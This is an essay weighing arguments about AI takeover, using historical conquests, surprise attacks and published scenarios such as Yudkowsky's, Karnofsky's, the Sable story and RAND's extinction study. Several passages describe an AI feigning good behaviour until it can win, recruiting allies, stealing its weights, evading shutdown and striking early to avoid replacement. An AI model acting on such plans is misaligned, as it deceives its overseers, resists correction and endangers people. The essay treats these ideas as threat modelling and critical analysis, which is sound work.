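Guerrillas who outlast an invader keep their own country but do not take over the invader's. An AI takeover would be more like a conquest, and AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo looked for precedents in his 2020 essay *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, fell in 1521. Francisco Pizarro had fewer than 200 men when he captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa in 1532. In the Indian Ocean, Afonso de Albuquerque used small Portuguese fleets to seize Goa, Malacca and Hormuz between 1510 and 1515. Kokotajlo infers that a small group can occasionally conquer large regions quickly, even if it has a tiny share of the world's resources, knows little about those regions at first, and is only somewhat better equipped and more cunning than its opponents.

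Historians have objected to the story of a few Spaniards defeating an empire. Matthew Restall, in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), emphasises the local peoples who fought beside the Spaniards and greatly outnumbered them. Tens of thousands of warriors from Tlaxcala and other cities hostile to the Aztecs joined the Spanish siege of Tenochtitlan. Smallpox had reached the city the year before, killing many people, including the emperor Cuitláhuac. Pizarro arrived as the Incas were finishing a civil war, and an independent Inca state survived in the mountains until 1572.

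Kokotajlo's Afonso example partly answers the point about disease. People around the Indian Ocean had long shared most diseases with Europe, so epidemics gave the Portuguese no comparable help. But Afonso mainly captured ports and controlled sea routes. He did not conquer the large inland states, and his attack on Aden in 1513 failed.

The role of allies is harder to assess. The Spaniards needed diplomatic skill to win over the Tlaxcalans, and an AI might also recruit people by exploiting their quarrels. But the Tlaxcalans had their own reasons for fighting the Aztecs, and they and the Spaniards used each other. With Tlaxcalan warriors included, the attacking force no longer looks tiny. An AI that needed allies on that scale would have to find large groups of people who thought its victory would benefit them, or who did not know whom they were helping.

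The famous conquests are also a selected sample. In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez marched about 300 men into Florida, and only four members of his expedition survived. If most small expeditions ended like this one, Cortés's success would be a poor guide to their odds. Kokotajlo needs only a few successes to show that such conquests are possible. Those successes are evidence against the view that an AI with few resources would have no chance, but they don't show that it would probably win.

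### Whose side an AI would be on

The usual lesson of Vietnam, that determined weaker sides can win, would not help an AI that attacked people while it had few resources. Its opponents could not go home, as the Americans did. If they understood that their survival was at stake, they would fight like the settlers Mack described, without the usual limits on effort or force. An AI could have the advantage Mack described only while people thought the danger was minor, because they would then weigh stopping it against other priorities, as the Americans did with the war in Vietnam.

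If the AI had already become the materially stronger side, people would be the guerrillas. They might not be able to win in the usual way, by outlasting their opponent, because an AI might have no electorate to tire of the war and no other home to withdraw to. Guerrillas also depend on some restraint by their opponents. In the Murid War of 1830 to 1859, the Russian army could make no headway against mountain fighters in the Caucasus, who used the beech forests of Chechnya as cover, until it felled so many trees that it virtually deforested the region, brought up heavy artillery and destroyed the fighters' strongholds. Russia was willing to keep fighting for the 29 years this took.

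The wars are also weak evidence about intelligence, because none of these researchers measured how clever each side was. The Vietnamese knew the country, had more at stake and could choose when to fight, so they did not have to outthink the United States in general. Better examples of skill beating numbers are the conventional wars on Arreguín-Toft's list in which the smaller side had well-prepared forces and used them well, such as Japan's victories over China in 1895 and Russia in 1905, and Israel's in 1967. Even for these wars, a forecaster would have to measure skill beforehand, because inferring it from the victory would make the argument circular.

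Strong states can also avoid wars they expect to lose, which makes strength look more decisive than it is. Yuri Zhukov, who studied almost 200 insurgencies since 1804, notes that researchers often attribute democracies' success in war to choosing their wars carefully. His own results support the view that democracies do better against insurgents, which counts against the idea that public opinion is mainly a weakness.

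The weaker side's choice of whether to fight pushes the figures the other way. Suppose strong states threaten 100 weaker ones. Sixty give in, and of the 40 that fight, 12 win. The weaker side has won 30 per cent of the wars but only 12 per cent of the confrontations. Nobody knows which effect is larger, so the 71.5 per cent success rate for strong states applies only to conflicts that became wars. An AI and the people opposing it might not have the same choices, especially if one side did not know that a conflict had begun.

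### Forecasting from strength alone

A chess player who scores 71.5 per cent against an opponent has an Elo rating about 160 points higher. A state with at least five times its opponent's power, even after halving its own, was about as likely to win a war as a player with this modest advantage is to win a game, ignoring draws. After 1950, such states won slightly less than half the time. Material advantage is therefore a poor predictor of victory, and governments' greater supply of soldiers and money is not enough reason to dismiss a rogue AI.

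This removes one objection to the argument about superintelligence, but it does not make the argument's forecast more reliable. For centuries, people expected the stronger army to win because its advantage was large and obvious. The forecast about superintelligence also relies mainly on one large advantage, skill. Defenders can reply that a superintelligence would be much further ahead of people than any general has been ahead of another. That may be true, but then human wars can't show how much such a lead would help.

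Sullivan's results suggest a way to improve such forecasts. Knowing what the major power wanted, and a few other facts about the two sides, raised the share of correct forecasts from 61 to 80 per cent without predicting any battles. For a conflict with an AI, the equivalent facts would include what the AI needed from people, whether it could take that by force, and what people believed was at stake. Forecasters could use these facts without predicting how a takeover would unfold, but they would need to know more than which side was smarter.

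Scholars with good theories of war have not been reliable forecasters. Mack wrote in the mid-1970s that Portugal would withdraw from its African colonies and Britain from Northern Ireland, and that only the timing and manner were undecided. Portugal's colonies were independent by the end of 1975, but Northern Ireland is still part of the United Kingdom. In March 2007, Arreguín-Toft wrote that the insurgents fighting American forces in Iraq were likely to win, but the government that the United States supported there outlasted them. He also described the defeat of the Taliban in Afghanistan as swift, but the Taliban retook Kabul in 2021.

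## Surprise attacks and what they say about outcomes

Under Vinge's Principle, moves are unpredictable because of a gap in intelligence, but governments often fail to predict attacks by people no smarter than themselves, because attackers hide their preparations and defenders misread what they can see. Many of these attackers later lost, so failing to predict an opponent's moves is not in itself a reason to expect defeat.

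### Pearl Harbor

On 7 December 1941, Japanese aircraft attacked the American naval base at Pearl Harbor in Hawaii, killing more than 2,400 people and destroying or damaging dozens of ships and planes. American officials already expected war with Japan, and their codebreakers had been reading its diplomatic messages for years. The National WWII Museum's *US Intelligence Failures at Pearl Harbor* describes two more specific warnings. In January 1941, the American ambassador in Tokyo passed on a report that Japan planned a surprise mass attack on Pearl Harbor if there was trouble with the United States. Days before the attack, naval analysts in Hawaii told the fleet's commander that they did not know exactly where four Japanese aircraft carriers were.

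Codebreaking cannot reveal what a country never transmits, as an article on HistoryNet explains, and success at it tempts people to think they are reading all of the other side's secrets. Japan's navy used different codes from its diplomats and changed them several times in the months before the attack on Pearl Harbor, and its fleet crossed the Pacific under strict radio silence. According to the U.S. Naval Institute (2009), the attack would not have succeeded without such careful preparation.

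The historian Roberta Wohlstetter gave the best-known explanation of the failure in *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962). She called the evidence that pointed to the attack "signals" and the misleading evidence around it "noise". The signals are easy to pick out only in hindsight. According to History News Network's *Roberta Wohlstetter*, the noise included reports that Japan might attack Siberia, the Panama Canal or the Philippines, and earlier alarms that had come to nothing.

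Even good warning signs can fail to convince anyone, because surprise attacks are rare. Suppose a country suffers one about every 5,000 days, and a certain sign appears just before 90 per cent of attacks and on 2 per cent of ordinary days. When the sign appears, the chance that an attack is coming is still below 1 per cent. Two independent signs of this quality raise the chance to about 29 per cent, and three raise it to about 95 per cent. But one harmless cause, such as a military exercise, can produce several signs at once, and then three signs are hardly better evidence than one.

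American planners also found it hard to believe that Japan would start a war it could not hope to win. They were right that Japan could not win, since the United States had about 12 times Japan's capacity to make war in 1937, by the historian Paul Kennedy's estimate. Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, who planned the attack, largely agreed with the planners. He had told Japan's prime minister that he could do well for six months or a year but had no confidence in what would follow. Japan's leaders went to war anyway, hoping that early victories would persuade the Americans to settle.

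In a study for the CIA, Northridge writes that the attack on Pearl Harbor crippled America's ability to retaliate for more than a year. That seems too strong, because American planes sank four Japanese aircraft carriers at the Battle of Midway six months later. By then American codebreakers could read part of Japan's main naval code and knew the attack on Midway was coming. The Americans had fewer carriers in that battle than the Japanese, so they owed the victory partly to predicting their opponent's move. American industry then built ships and aircraft much faster than Japan could, and Japan surrendered in 1945.

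### Israel in October 1973

On 6 October 1973, Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on Yom Kippur, the holiest day of the Jewish year. Israel had seen their armies gathering for weeks. But its military intelligence believed that Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft and missiles that could strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not fight without Egypt.

Before the 1973 war, Israeli analysts had an innocent explanation for each sign of an attack, as the military historian Azar Gat recounts in *Strategic Surprise—Always?*, an article for the Israeli research institute INSS. Egypt held exercises along the Suez Canal every year, so the analysts thought its build-up there was another exercise. Israel had shot down 12 Syrian aircraft on 13 September, so they thought Syria was preparing to defend itself.

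An earlier false alarm had also weakened the position of those who were worried. In May 1973, Israel's commanders thought an attack more likely than they did in October, but none came. The chief of staff, David Elazar, later complained that after being wrong in May he could no longer argue effectively with his intelligence officers.

The night before the attack, Ashraf Marwan, a confidant of Egypt's President Sadat, warned Israel that war was about to begin. Israel started to mobilise, but it held its tanks back from their forward positions near the canal because it feared Egypt would see their advance as preparation for an Israeli attack. Egyptian troops crossed the canal within hours, and Syrian tanks broke through on the Golan Heights.

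Israel recovered within days. By the ceasefire in late October, its troops had surrounded an Egyptian army and come within artillery range of Damascus. More than 2,600 Israeli soldiers died in the war, but the military result was what Israel's intelligence officers would have predicted.

They wrongly assumed that Sadat would attack only if he could win. He attacked to break a diplomatic deadlock, and Egypt recovered the Sinai peninsula from Israel through the peace treaty of 1979. An observer who predicted only that Israel would win the war would have been right, but would have missed what Egypt gained from it.

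### Whether better warnings would help

In *Surprise Attack* (1982), the political scientist Richard Betts argued that surprise attacks succeed because political leaders do not believe the warnings they receive. Stalin had abundant evidence in 1941 that Germany was about to invade, but he thought he could prevent the attack by not taking any defensive measure that might provoke Hitler. According to *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, American intelligence gave clear warning before the Korean War, the Tet Offensive and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, but presidents pursuing other policies did not recognise it.

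In *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), Betts argued that reorganising the intelligence services cannot prevent such failures and that most proposed remedies create new problems. For example, planning for the worst case means responding to many false alarms, after which people stop listening, as they did to Elazar. Betts also tells of a British Foreign Office researcher who served from 1903 to 1950 and denied every year that war was coming. The man supposedly said, "I was only wrong twice." He was right in almost every year but missed both world wars.

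*Analysis, War, and Decision* also cites the historian Avi Shlaim's point that a successful warning can look false. If the defender prepares and the attacker cancels, it is hard to tell the warning from a false alarm.

Dahl, in *Intelligence and Surprise Attack*, objects that researchers have mostly studied failures. He compared these with cases in which warnings worked, and concluded that success depends on precise intelligence about a particular attack and on leaders willing to use it. In a talk reported by START, an American research centre on terrorism, he gave the example of the navy codebreaker Joseph Rochefort. A few months after Pearl Harbor, Rochefort warned his commanders of another possible Japanese operation. He had not fully broken the code, and they told him there was no sign of an attack. Two Japanese aircraft then bombed Honolulu at night and did no damage. Before Midway,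 Rochefort had much better evidence from the code, and his commanders acted on it.

Betts and Dahl both think leaders dismiss vague warnings, but they disagree about whether anyone can reliably get better ones. In February 2022 American intelligence announced that Russia was about to invade Ukraine, and the date it gave was off by only two days. Gat suspects that a senior source in Moscow supplied the information. Spies and codebreakers can sometimes predict a move without being as clever as the planner, because they gain access to the plan. With an AI, the nearest equivalent would be reading its reasoning before it acted. METR's investigators read the reasoning of the agents that attacked Hugging Face only after the attack.

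Defenders can also prepare without knowing whether an attack is coming. In the week before the 1973 war, Israel raised the number of tanks on the Golan Heights from 77 to 177, although its analysts still thought war unlikely. Gat credits this decision with saving the Golan, along with one earlier that year to station a reserve tank brigade closer to the front. The commanders had asked what the outcome would be if Syria did attack, which they could answer by counting tanks.

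### Two recent attacks

On 7 October 2023, the Palestinian armed group Hamas broke through the fence around Gaza, killed about 1,200 people in Israel and took more than 250 hostages. Israel had obtained a version of the attack plan at least a year before. Wirtz (2024), in *Michael Handel, October 7, and The Theory of Surprise*, explains that officials who read it did not dispute its authenticity but judged Hamas too weak to carry it out. They assumed Hamas would have to fight its way through an alert army, but the units on the border were at half strength that day because of a holiday.

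The Israeli army's inquiry, published in February 2025, found that planners had expected an invasion through at most eight points on the border, but Hamas had prepared more than 60 routes. Dahl's two conditions help explain the failure. Israel had detailed intelligence about the plan but not about its date, and the leaders who could have acted on it did not take it seriously.

James Wirtz builds on the strategist Michael Handel's paradox that the riskier an attack looks, the less the victim expects it, and so the less risky it becomes. This affects strong defenders most, because they judge an attack by asking who would win the war that followed. In 1941, 1973 and 2023, the defenders' confidence about the outcome helped keep them from seeing the attack coming. People sure they could defeat a rogue AI in an open fight might likewise wrongly assume that it wouldn't attack.

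Hamas had hoped to reach the West Bank but got about halfway. Its leaders seem to have expected Israel to respond with air strikes, not an invasion. Israel killed most of those leaders and, according to Gaza's health ministry, tens of thousands of other people. Its army destroyed much of Gaza. Hamas still existed when the two sides agreed to a ceasefire in October 2025.

Ukraine surprised Russia with a drone attack on 1 June 2025, more than three years into their war. Its security service had smuggled 117 small drones into Russia and hidden them in wooden cabins on lorries, which drivers parked near several air bases. One base was in Siberia, more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine. Russia knew that Ukraine wanted to destroy its bombers and had moved many of them far from the front, but this did not protect them from drones launched near the bases.

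Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft. American officials told Reuters that up to 20 were hit and about ten destroyed. Russia no longer builds some of these bombers, so the losses will last. Even so, Russia launched a large missile and drone attack on Ukrainian cities within a week. Ukraine's attack was ingenious and nobody on the Russian side foresaw it, but it made Russia's bombing campaign harder without ending it.

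### How the surprise attackers fared

Gat lists 13 twentieth-century wars that began with an attempt at surprise, and says that the attacker achieved it every time. He rejects the objection that failed attempts have gone unnoticed, because historians know the century's wars so well. His list would still omit any attack that planners called off because the defender had prepared, so it may overstate the attackers' success. But surprise at the start of a war has clearly been easy to achieve.

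Victory has been much harder. The following table sorts Gat's 13 cases by how the war ended for the side that attacked.

| Result for the attacker | Surprise attacks |
|---|---|
| Largely got what it wanted | Japan on Russia (1904), China on India (1962), Israel on Egypt (1967), Soviet Union on Czechoslovakia (1968) |
| Mixed | China on UN forces in Korea (1950), Israel on Egypt (1956), Egypt and Syria on Israel (1973) |
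| Ended roughly where it began | North Korea on South Korea (1950), Iraq on Iran (1980) |
| Lost | Germany on the Soviet Union (1941), Japan on the United States (1941), Argentina on the Falkland Islands (1982), Iraq on Kuwait (1990) |

Only four of the 13 attackers clearly succeeded, although historians might classify the mixed cases differently. Material strength explains much of the pattern. All four losers ended up fighting opponents with greater resources, and so did North Korea after the United States intervened. China and the Soviet Union were stronger than the countries they attacked and would probably have won without surprise. The exceptions are Japan in 1904 and Israel in 1967, which won as the smaller side.

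Helfstein's *Backfire* (2011) reached a similar conclusion from centrally planned surprise attacks between 1950 and 1990. The attacks usually caught the victim unprepared but rarely achieved the attacker's wider aims, and the most damaging ones led to especially bloody wars. Helfstein argues that people become more willing to take risks after a large loss, so the victim fights back even when its chances are worse than before. The Strategy Bridge's *Surprise and Shock in Warfare* (2020) likewise concludes that surprise usually helps win a battle or campaign, but more rarely a war.

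These cases do not contradict the rule that a surprising move by a much stronger player is bad news for the opponent, because governments make far more mistakes than a strong chess engine does.

### One decisive blow

Wirtz argues that a successful surprise briefly removes the defender from the contest, letting the attacker do things that would be impossible against an alert opponent. On 11 September 2001, two five-man teams with box cutters destroyed the World Trade Center. Once the surprise fades, the defender can fight back, and the stronger side usually wins.

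Defenders of the argument reply that a superintelligence would understand this and wait to attack until it could win before the advantage of surprise faded. Japan could sink battleships at Pearl Harbor but could not reach the shipyards that replaced them. An AI could behave well for years while it arranged an attack that left nobody able to respond. If the defenders are right, the attacks in the table failed because the attackers struck without the means to win, and a smarter agent would not do that.

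This reply assumes that the AI could know when one blow would be enough. Some surprise attackers misjudged that. Hitler expected the Soviet Union to collapse within months, and Japan expected Americans to lose heart. They had to guess how people would react to the attack and could not test the guess beforehand. Greater intelligence would improve such guesses, but it could not make up for facts that the defenders had kept hidden.

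Suppose an AI considers 100 plans, of which two would work. It recognises both, but it also wrongly judges 1% of bad plans certain to succeed. About three plans would then look certain, and one of them would fail. If the error rate were 0.01%, nearly every plan that looked certain would work. The dispute is therefore partly about how rarely a superintelligence would be wrong about its opponents.

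Defenders can make such mistakes more likely. During the Cold War, strategists feared a nuclear strike that would destroy a country's missiles before it could launch them. The strategist Colin Gray notes that new technology had made decisive attacks with little or no warning seem more achievable. The United States and the Soviet Union both put missiles on submarines, so neither could be sure of finding all of the other's. They did not need to predict when or how the other might attack. Backup systems and shutdown methods might work in a similar way if people could keep them secret from an AI.

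An AI might also attack early because it could be replaced while it waits. Suppose it puts its chance of success at 60 per cent today and 95 per cent in a year, but there is a 5 per cent chance each month that its developers will replace it. It has a 54 per cent chance of lasting the year, so waiting would reduce its overall chance of success to about 51 per cent. If it cares only about taking over, it will attack today, even though it puts its chance of failure at 40 per cent. A failed attack could still kill a great many people.

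## What a concrete takeover scenario can and cannot prove

An AI that waited to attack until it was nearly certain to win would need a plan that could defeat humanity. Sceptics often ask for an example, and several writers on AI risk have offered one. These lower-bound scenarios are plans that humans can think of, meant to show the least that a smarter agent could do.

Suppose an amateur playing Stockfish notices that Stockfish could checkmate in two moves. The amateur then knows the game is lost, even if Stockfish ends it some other way. Similarly, if people can think of a plan that would work, an agent that knows what they know and reasons better can think of it too. The agent will use that plan unless it finds one it rates higher, so:

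P(agent succeeds if it tries) ≥ P(the human plan succeeds if the agent uses it)

A concrete takeover plan can set a lower bound on a smarter agent's chance of success. The bound can fail if the agent wrongly prefers a worse plan, which should be rare for a superintelligence, or if the plan relies on something the agent doesn't have, such as money or a laboratory. People who read the plan can also prepare for it, so publishing it may lower the bound.

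### Scenarios that writers on AI risk have offered

*AGI Ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022) gives the best-known concrete takeover scenario. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is an AI that can do most of the mental work humans can. In the scenario, an AI with internet access gets people to make microscopic machines without knowing whom they are helping. The machines copy themselves, spread around the world and kill everyone at the same moment. Yudkowsky chose this technology because researchers had already analysed what physics would allow it to do.

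Holden Karnofsky, a writer and grant-maker, describes a scenario that requires much less intelligence in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), on his blog Cold Takes. Developing an AI takes far more computing power than running it. Using a colleague's estimates, he calculates that a company that had just trained the first AI able to do any remote worker's job could run several hundred million copies for a year on the same computers. That is 5 to 10 per cent of the size of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more computers, and do research that let them run more copies on each one.

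In Karnofsky's account, these AIs would mostly behave well until they could win. Meanwhile they would recruit human allies, through threats or genuine promises, and acquire property where nobody could switch them off. This makes two of the argument's five premises easier to meet, because the AIs would not need to be smarter than people and would no longer start with few resources.

Karnofsky's scenario relies on the AIs cooperating against humans, which he assumes at the outset. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did cooperate, but nearly all ran on the same model, so their cooperation is weak evidence that AIs from rival companies would cooperate. Karnofsky calls his account of how AIs would avoid being shut down "necessarily speculative".

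The longest of these scenarios takes up three chapters of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. According to Kraus, an AI called Sable gets past its safeguards, steals its own weights and secretly runs a copy of itself. It then causes a pandemic, makes itself much smarter and invents microscopic self-copying factories. In the book's online *Resources for Part II*, Yudkowsky and Soares say the story "isn't a prediction" and warn against fixating on one narrative. They designed it to be especially slow and easy to understand compared with other plausible scenarios, but its ending is their best guess at what is physically possible.

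### Why a detailed story seems likelier than it is

A story can never be more likely than the outcome it leads to, because the outcome happens whenever the story does. Adding a detail can lower the story's probability but never raise it. If a story has five steps, each with a 70 per cent chance given the earlier ones, its probability is 0.7^5, or about 17 per cent.

People often judge a detailed scenario to be more likely than the general outcome it includes. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1983) tested this in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* by asking professional forecasters about the following year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would suspend relations. The second event is a special case of the first,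 but the forecasters typically gave it 0.47 per cent, against 0.14 per cent for the first. The invasion made the break in relations easier to imagine by giving a reason for it.

Someone who reads the story of Sable may become more afraid of AI without learning anything about it. But a story can also give readers a good reason to raise their estimate of the risk. If you thought software could never affect the physical world, and the story shows you that it could hire people, your earlier estimate was too low. To check whether you have a good reason, you can ask which step you previously thought impossible.

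Yudkowsky and Soares invite unconvinced readers to write their own detailed story in which things go well. In *Why did you pick this setup?*, they write that such stories usually make the AI unrealistically powerless or unrealistically easy to align. The invitation is a reasonable challenge to someone who is sure that humanity would win. But any particular optimistic story is unlikely, just as any particular takeover story is, so its flaws are weak evidence about the chance of a good outcome.

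### Many routes to the same end

Yudkowsky and Soares say their story follows one of many routes to the same end. If so, that end can be likely even though the story itself is improbable. For example, if ten independent routes each have a 10 per cent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 per cent.

Routes to takeover are unlikely to be independent, though. Suppose every route requires the AI to run copies of itself on computers that people cannot switch off, and there is a 20 per cent chance that it can. If it can, each route has an independent 50 per cent chance of working. Each route still has a 10 per cent chance overall, but the chance that at least one works is now just under 20 per cent. So anyone who lists many routes has to say what they have in common.

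Listing the ways something could happen also tends to make it seem more likely. In a 1994 paper on support theory, Tversky and Derek Koehler asked students how likely it was that a random death had a natural cause, and the average answer was 58 per cent. Other students judged heart disease, cancer and all other natural causes separately, and their answers added up to 73 per cent. Psychologists call this unpacking. A list of ten ways an AI could win, or ten ways it could fail, will tend to raise people's estimates of whichever outcome it describes.

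People also give too little weight to whatever a list omits. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a list of reasons why a car might not start. When they left out several important reasons, people raised their estimates for "all other problems" much less than they should have. Even experienced mechanics made this mistake. So a reader who sees three possible routes to extinction will probably underestimate the chance of extinction by any other route.

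A sceptic can make a different mistake by dividing a forecast into many steps and multiplying their probabilities. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver named six stages that Donald Trump had to get through to win the Republican presidential nomination. A 50 per cent chance at each stage gave Trump about a 2 per cent chance overall, but he won. Yudkowsky later called this kind of error the multiple-stage fallacy.

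Part of the error is judging each stage by its odds at the start. A candidate who has survived four stages is probably stronger than he first looked, so he should have a better chance at the fifth. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that an AI is very capable and gets through each step of a plan 95 per cent of the time, and a 40 per cent chance that it is less capable and gets through each step 32.5 per cent of the time. At the start, each step has a 70 per cent chance of success, as in the earlier example, but the chance of getting through all five is about 47 per cent instead of 17.

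Forecasters also hesitate to give any step a probability close to 100 per cent, even when one is justified. Anyone can therefore make an event look unlikely by dividing it into enough steps.

### Whether the plan would work

The main criticism of lower-bound scenarios is that the bound is only as high as the plan's chance of success. A plan with a 1 per cent chance of working shows only that a smarter agent would have at least a 1 per cent chance, so someone has to check each step. If a sceptic finds a gap and the defender replies that a superintelligence would find a way round it, the defender is relying on the general argument that a smarter adversary would win somehow, and the scenario no longer supports that argument.

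Yudkowsky recalls critics of his takeover scenario asking how even a superintelligence could predict the shape a protein folds into. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of most proteins in a standard test with high accuracy. This answered one objection to the scenario, but predicting the shape of a natural protein is much easier than designing parts that assemble themselves into a working factory. AlphaFold 2 had also learned from roughly 170,000 structures that laboratories had worked out.

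Kraus finds the human side of the Sable story less plausible than the technology. Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, but its developer does no real safety testing and no government has meaningful rules for AI. Intelligence agencies blame human hackers for Sable's attacks, and nobody suspects an AI during a plague that lasts for years.

Yudkowsky and Soares say they made the company fairly careful, to give Sable a challenge, but not careful enough, partly because that is realistic. In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, they add that real events are often stranger than fiction. They think readers would have rejected a story in which a company won a defence contract while its chatbot was calling itself Adolf Hitler, but something close to that happened at the AI company xAI. This is a fair reason not to reject a story just because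 it is strange, but it does not explain why every institution in the story would miss the danger.

Some of the story's assumptions are about the AI's design. *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lists changes that AI in Context made in its video retelling to bring Sable closer to today's systems. In the book, Sable reasons in raw numbers instead of ordinary language. If developers kept AI reasoning readable, as it was for the Hugging Face agents, an AI like Sable would find it harder to plan in secret.

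A story with definite steps is easier to check than a bare claim that the AI would win. Yet critics who call the whole case unfalsifiable, as *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* does, also object that the book gives a third of its space to fiction.

### RAND's search for a route to extinction

In May 2025, researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute known for its work on nuclear strategy, published the most direct attempt to check such routes. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He worked with an engineer and a mathematician to try to disprove the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They asked whether an AI could kill everyone, leaving aside whether it would want to.

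Vermeer's team considered three methods.

| Method | What limits it | RAND's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Even the world's 12,000 or more warheads could not reach everyone, and some people would survive the nuclear winter | No plausible way to cause extinction |
| Engineered pandemic | A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and communities would isolate themselves | Could not rule it out |
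| Deliberate global heating with gases far more potent than carbon dioxide | The AI would have to organise and hide production on an industrial scale | A real threat, but AI's part in it is unclear |

The RAND team thought a few thousand survivors might be enough to rebuild the population, so a method had to kill almost everyone to count as an extinction threat. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), their report acknowledged that methods used in combination could each be less lethal, because one could kill the survivors of another. A collapsed society would also be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster.

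In every case, the AI would need to:

- aim at extinction
- gain control over important physical systems
- persuade or deceive people for long enough
- keep running after the people who maintained it had died.

Vermeer concluded that extinction would be very hard to bring about but "not completely out of the realm of possibility". He recommended safety research, fewer nuclear weapons and better pandemic monitoring, but opposed stopping AI development.

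The RAND report's findings are less reassuring than they first seem, because three failed scenarios could not prove its hypothesis that no workable extinction scenario exists. A single workable scenario would disprove it, and the report described global heating as "a potential falsification." The study is most useful as a reply to people who think extinction would be easy, since it explains what an AI would have to overcome in each scenario.

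Extinction is also much harder to achieve than victory. In *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory replied to RAND that conquerors rarely kill everyone. In 1940 the Netherlands surrendered after Germany bombed Rotterdam and killed about 1,150 people, roughly 0.01 per cent of the population. The organisation argues that once an AI controlled the world, it could take as long as it liked to do anything else.

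This is a good objection to using RAND's study as evidence that humanity would win a conflict. An AI in control could also keep people working as maintainers until it had replaced them, which would remove one of RAND's four requirements. But the Dutch example is weaker than it looks, because the German army had already overrun much of the country and most people could expect to survive an occupation. People who expected to die after surrendering would have little reason to stop fighting.

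### Luuk's model of how much intelligence speeds things up

Yudkowsky's scenario also depends on how quickly an AI could invent something new. Hendrik Luuk, a researcher at the drug company Pfizer and the University of Tartu, argues that greater intelligence cannot do much to shorten the experiments that invention requires. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, describes a chain of conditions that together would produce a fast catastrophe, in which each rapid step takes no more than a couple of weeks:

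1. A superintelligent AI exists.
2. It already has the knowledge it needs, or gets it quickly.
3. It quickly turns that knowledge into control over something dangerous.
4. With both, it has the power to cause a catastrophe.
5. It uses that power quickly.

Luuk mainly disputes that an AI could quickly get the knowledge it needs when this requires physical experiments. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 but did not detect it until 2012. Archimedes could not have discovered relativity, however brilliant he was, because he lacked the observations and mathematics it relied on. But slow experiments would block only a fast catastrophe, so one that took years would still be possible.

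Luuk then simulates an agent that searches for improvements by testing ideas, some of which become available only after earlier discoveries. The agent's intelligence, β, is the probability that it picks the best idea available. Otherwise it picks one at random, and r is the share of ideas that would help:

chance of picking a useful idea = β + (1 − β) × r

The speed-up is this chance for a smart agent divided by the chance for an ordinary one. Luuk sets β, the agent's intelligence level, at 0.9 for a superintelligence and 0.1 for an ordinary agent. If half the ideas are useful, the superintelligence is about 1.7 times as fast, because the ordinary agent often succeeds by luck. If one idea in ten is useful, it is 4.8 times as fast. As useful ideas become rarer, the speed-up approaches but never exceeds nine, the ratio of the two intelligence levels.

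Luuk ran six scenarios 100 times at each of five intelligence levels and measured how long the agent took to find every improvement available to it.

| Scenario | Time per test | Ideas certain to be useless | Knowledge at the start | Steps needing approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connecting the dots | 1 | None | 70% | None |
| Disaster waiting to happen | 1 | 75% | 70% | None |
| Digital | 1 | 90% | 10% | None |
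| Digital with approvals | 1 | 90% | 10% | 10 |
| Physical | 100 | 90% | 10% | None |
| Physical with approvals | 100 | 90% | 10% | 10 |

In "connecting the dots", where every idea might be useful, the superintelligence was only 1.8 times as fast as the ordinary agent. In "disaster waiting to happen", it was 7.5 times as fast, but its own time rose only from 12 steps to 13. The ratio grew because the ordinary agent wasted time on useless ideas. Luuk concludes that a large speed-up doesn't imply fast progress. Even an agent that always chose the best idea needed 902 units of time in the physical scenario, compared with 9.4 in the digital one.

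In the digital scenario, approvals cut the superintelligence's speed-up over the ordinary agent from 8.6 to 2.8. Suppose an ordinary agent needs 90 days for a task and a superintelligence needs 10. If both must also wait 30 days for permission, they take 120 and 40 days, and the ratio falls from nine to three. But the superintelligence still finishes 80 days earlier, just as it would have without the wait. Required delays help people most if they use the time to check what the AI is doing.

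### How much depends on Luuk's assumptions

The cap exists because Luuk defines intelligence as a probability, β, which cannot exceed 1. An agent can therefore be at most ten times as fast as one whose β is 0.1. If human scientists picked the best idea only once in 1,000 attempts, the cap would be 1,000 times. Nobody knows their actual β, so we cannot use the model to work out how large a superintelligence's advantage would be.

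The simulation also lets intelligence affect only which idea the agent tests next, whereas real researchers use it to design better tests too. A technician looking for a break in one of a cable's 64 sections would need about 32 tests on average if they tested the sections one by one, but only six if they tested half the remaining cable each time. Luuk does not claim to have modelled test design, and acknowledges that the simulation leaves out competition between developers, reasoning without experiments and combining earlier results.

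According to Kraus, Yudkowsky and Soares give similar reasons for expecting fast progress. They think a superintelligence would learn more from existing data, use simulations, design technology with enough margin for error to work despite remaining uncertainty, and use its first experiments to build faster laboratories. Kraus accepts that these methods could speed up progress a great deal, but doubts that they would make self-copying factories easy, especially for an AI only moderately smarter than people.

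Luuk adds that control over real systems matters more than intelligence, and expresses an agent's competence as:

competence = I × K × C + K × C + C

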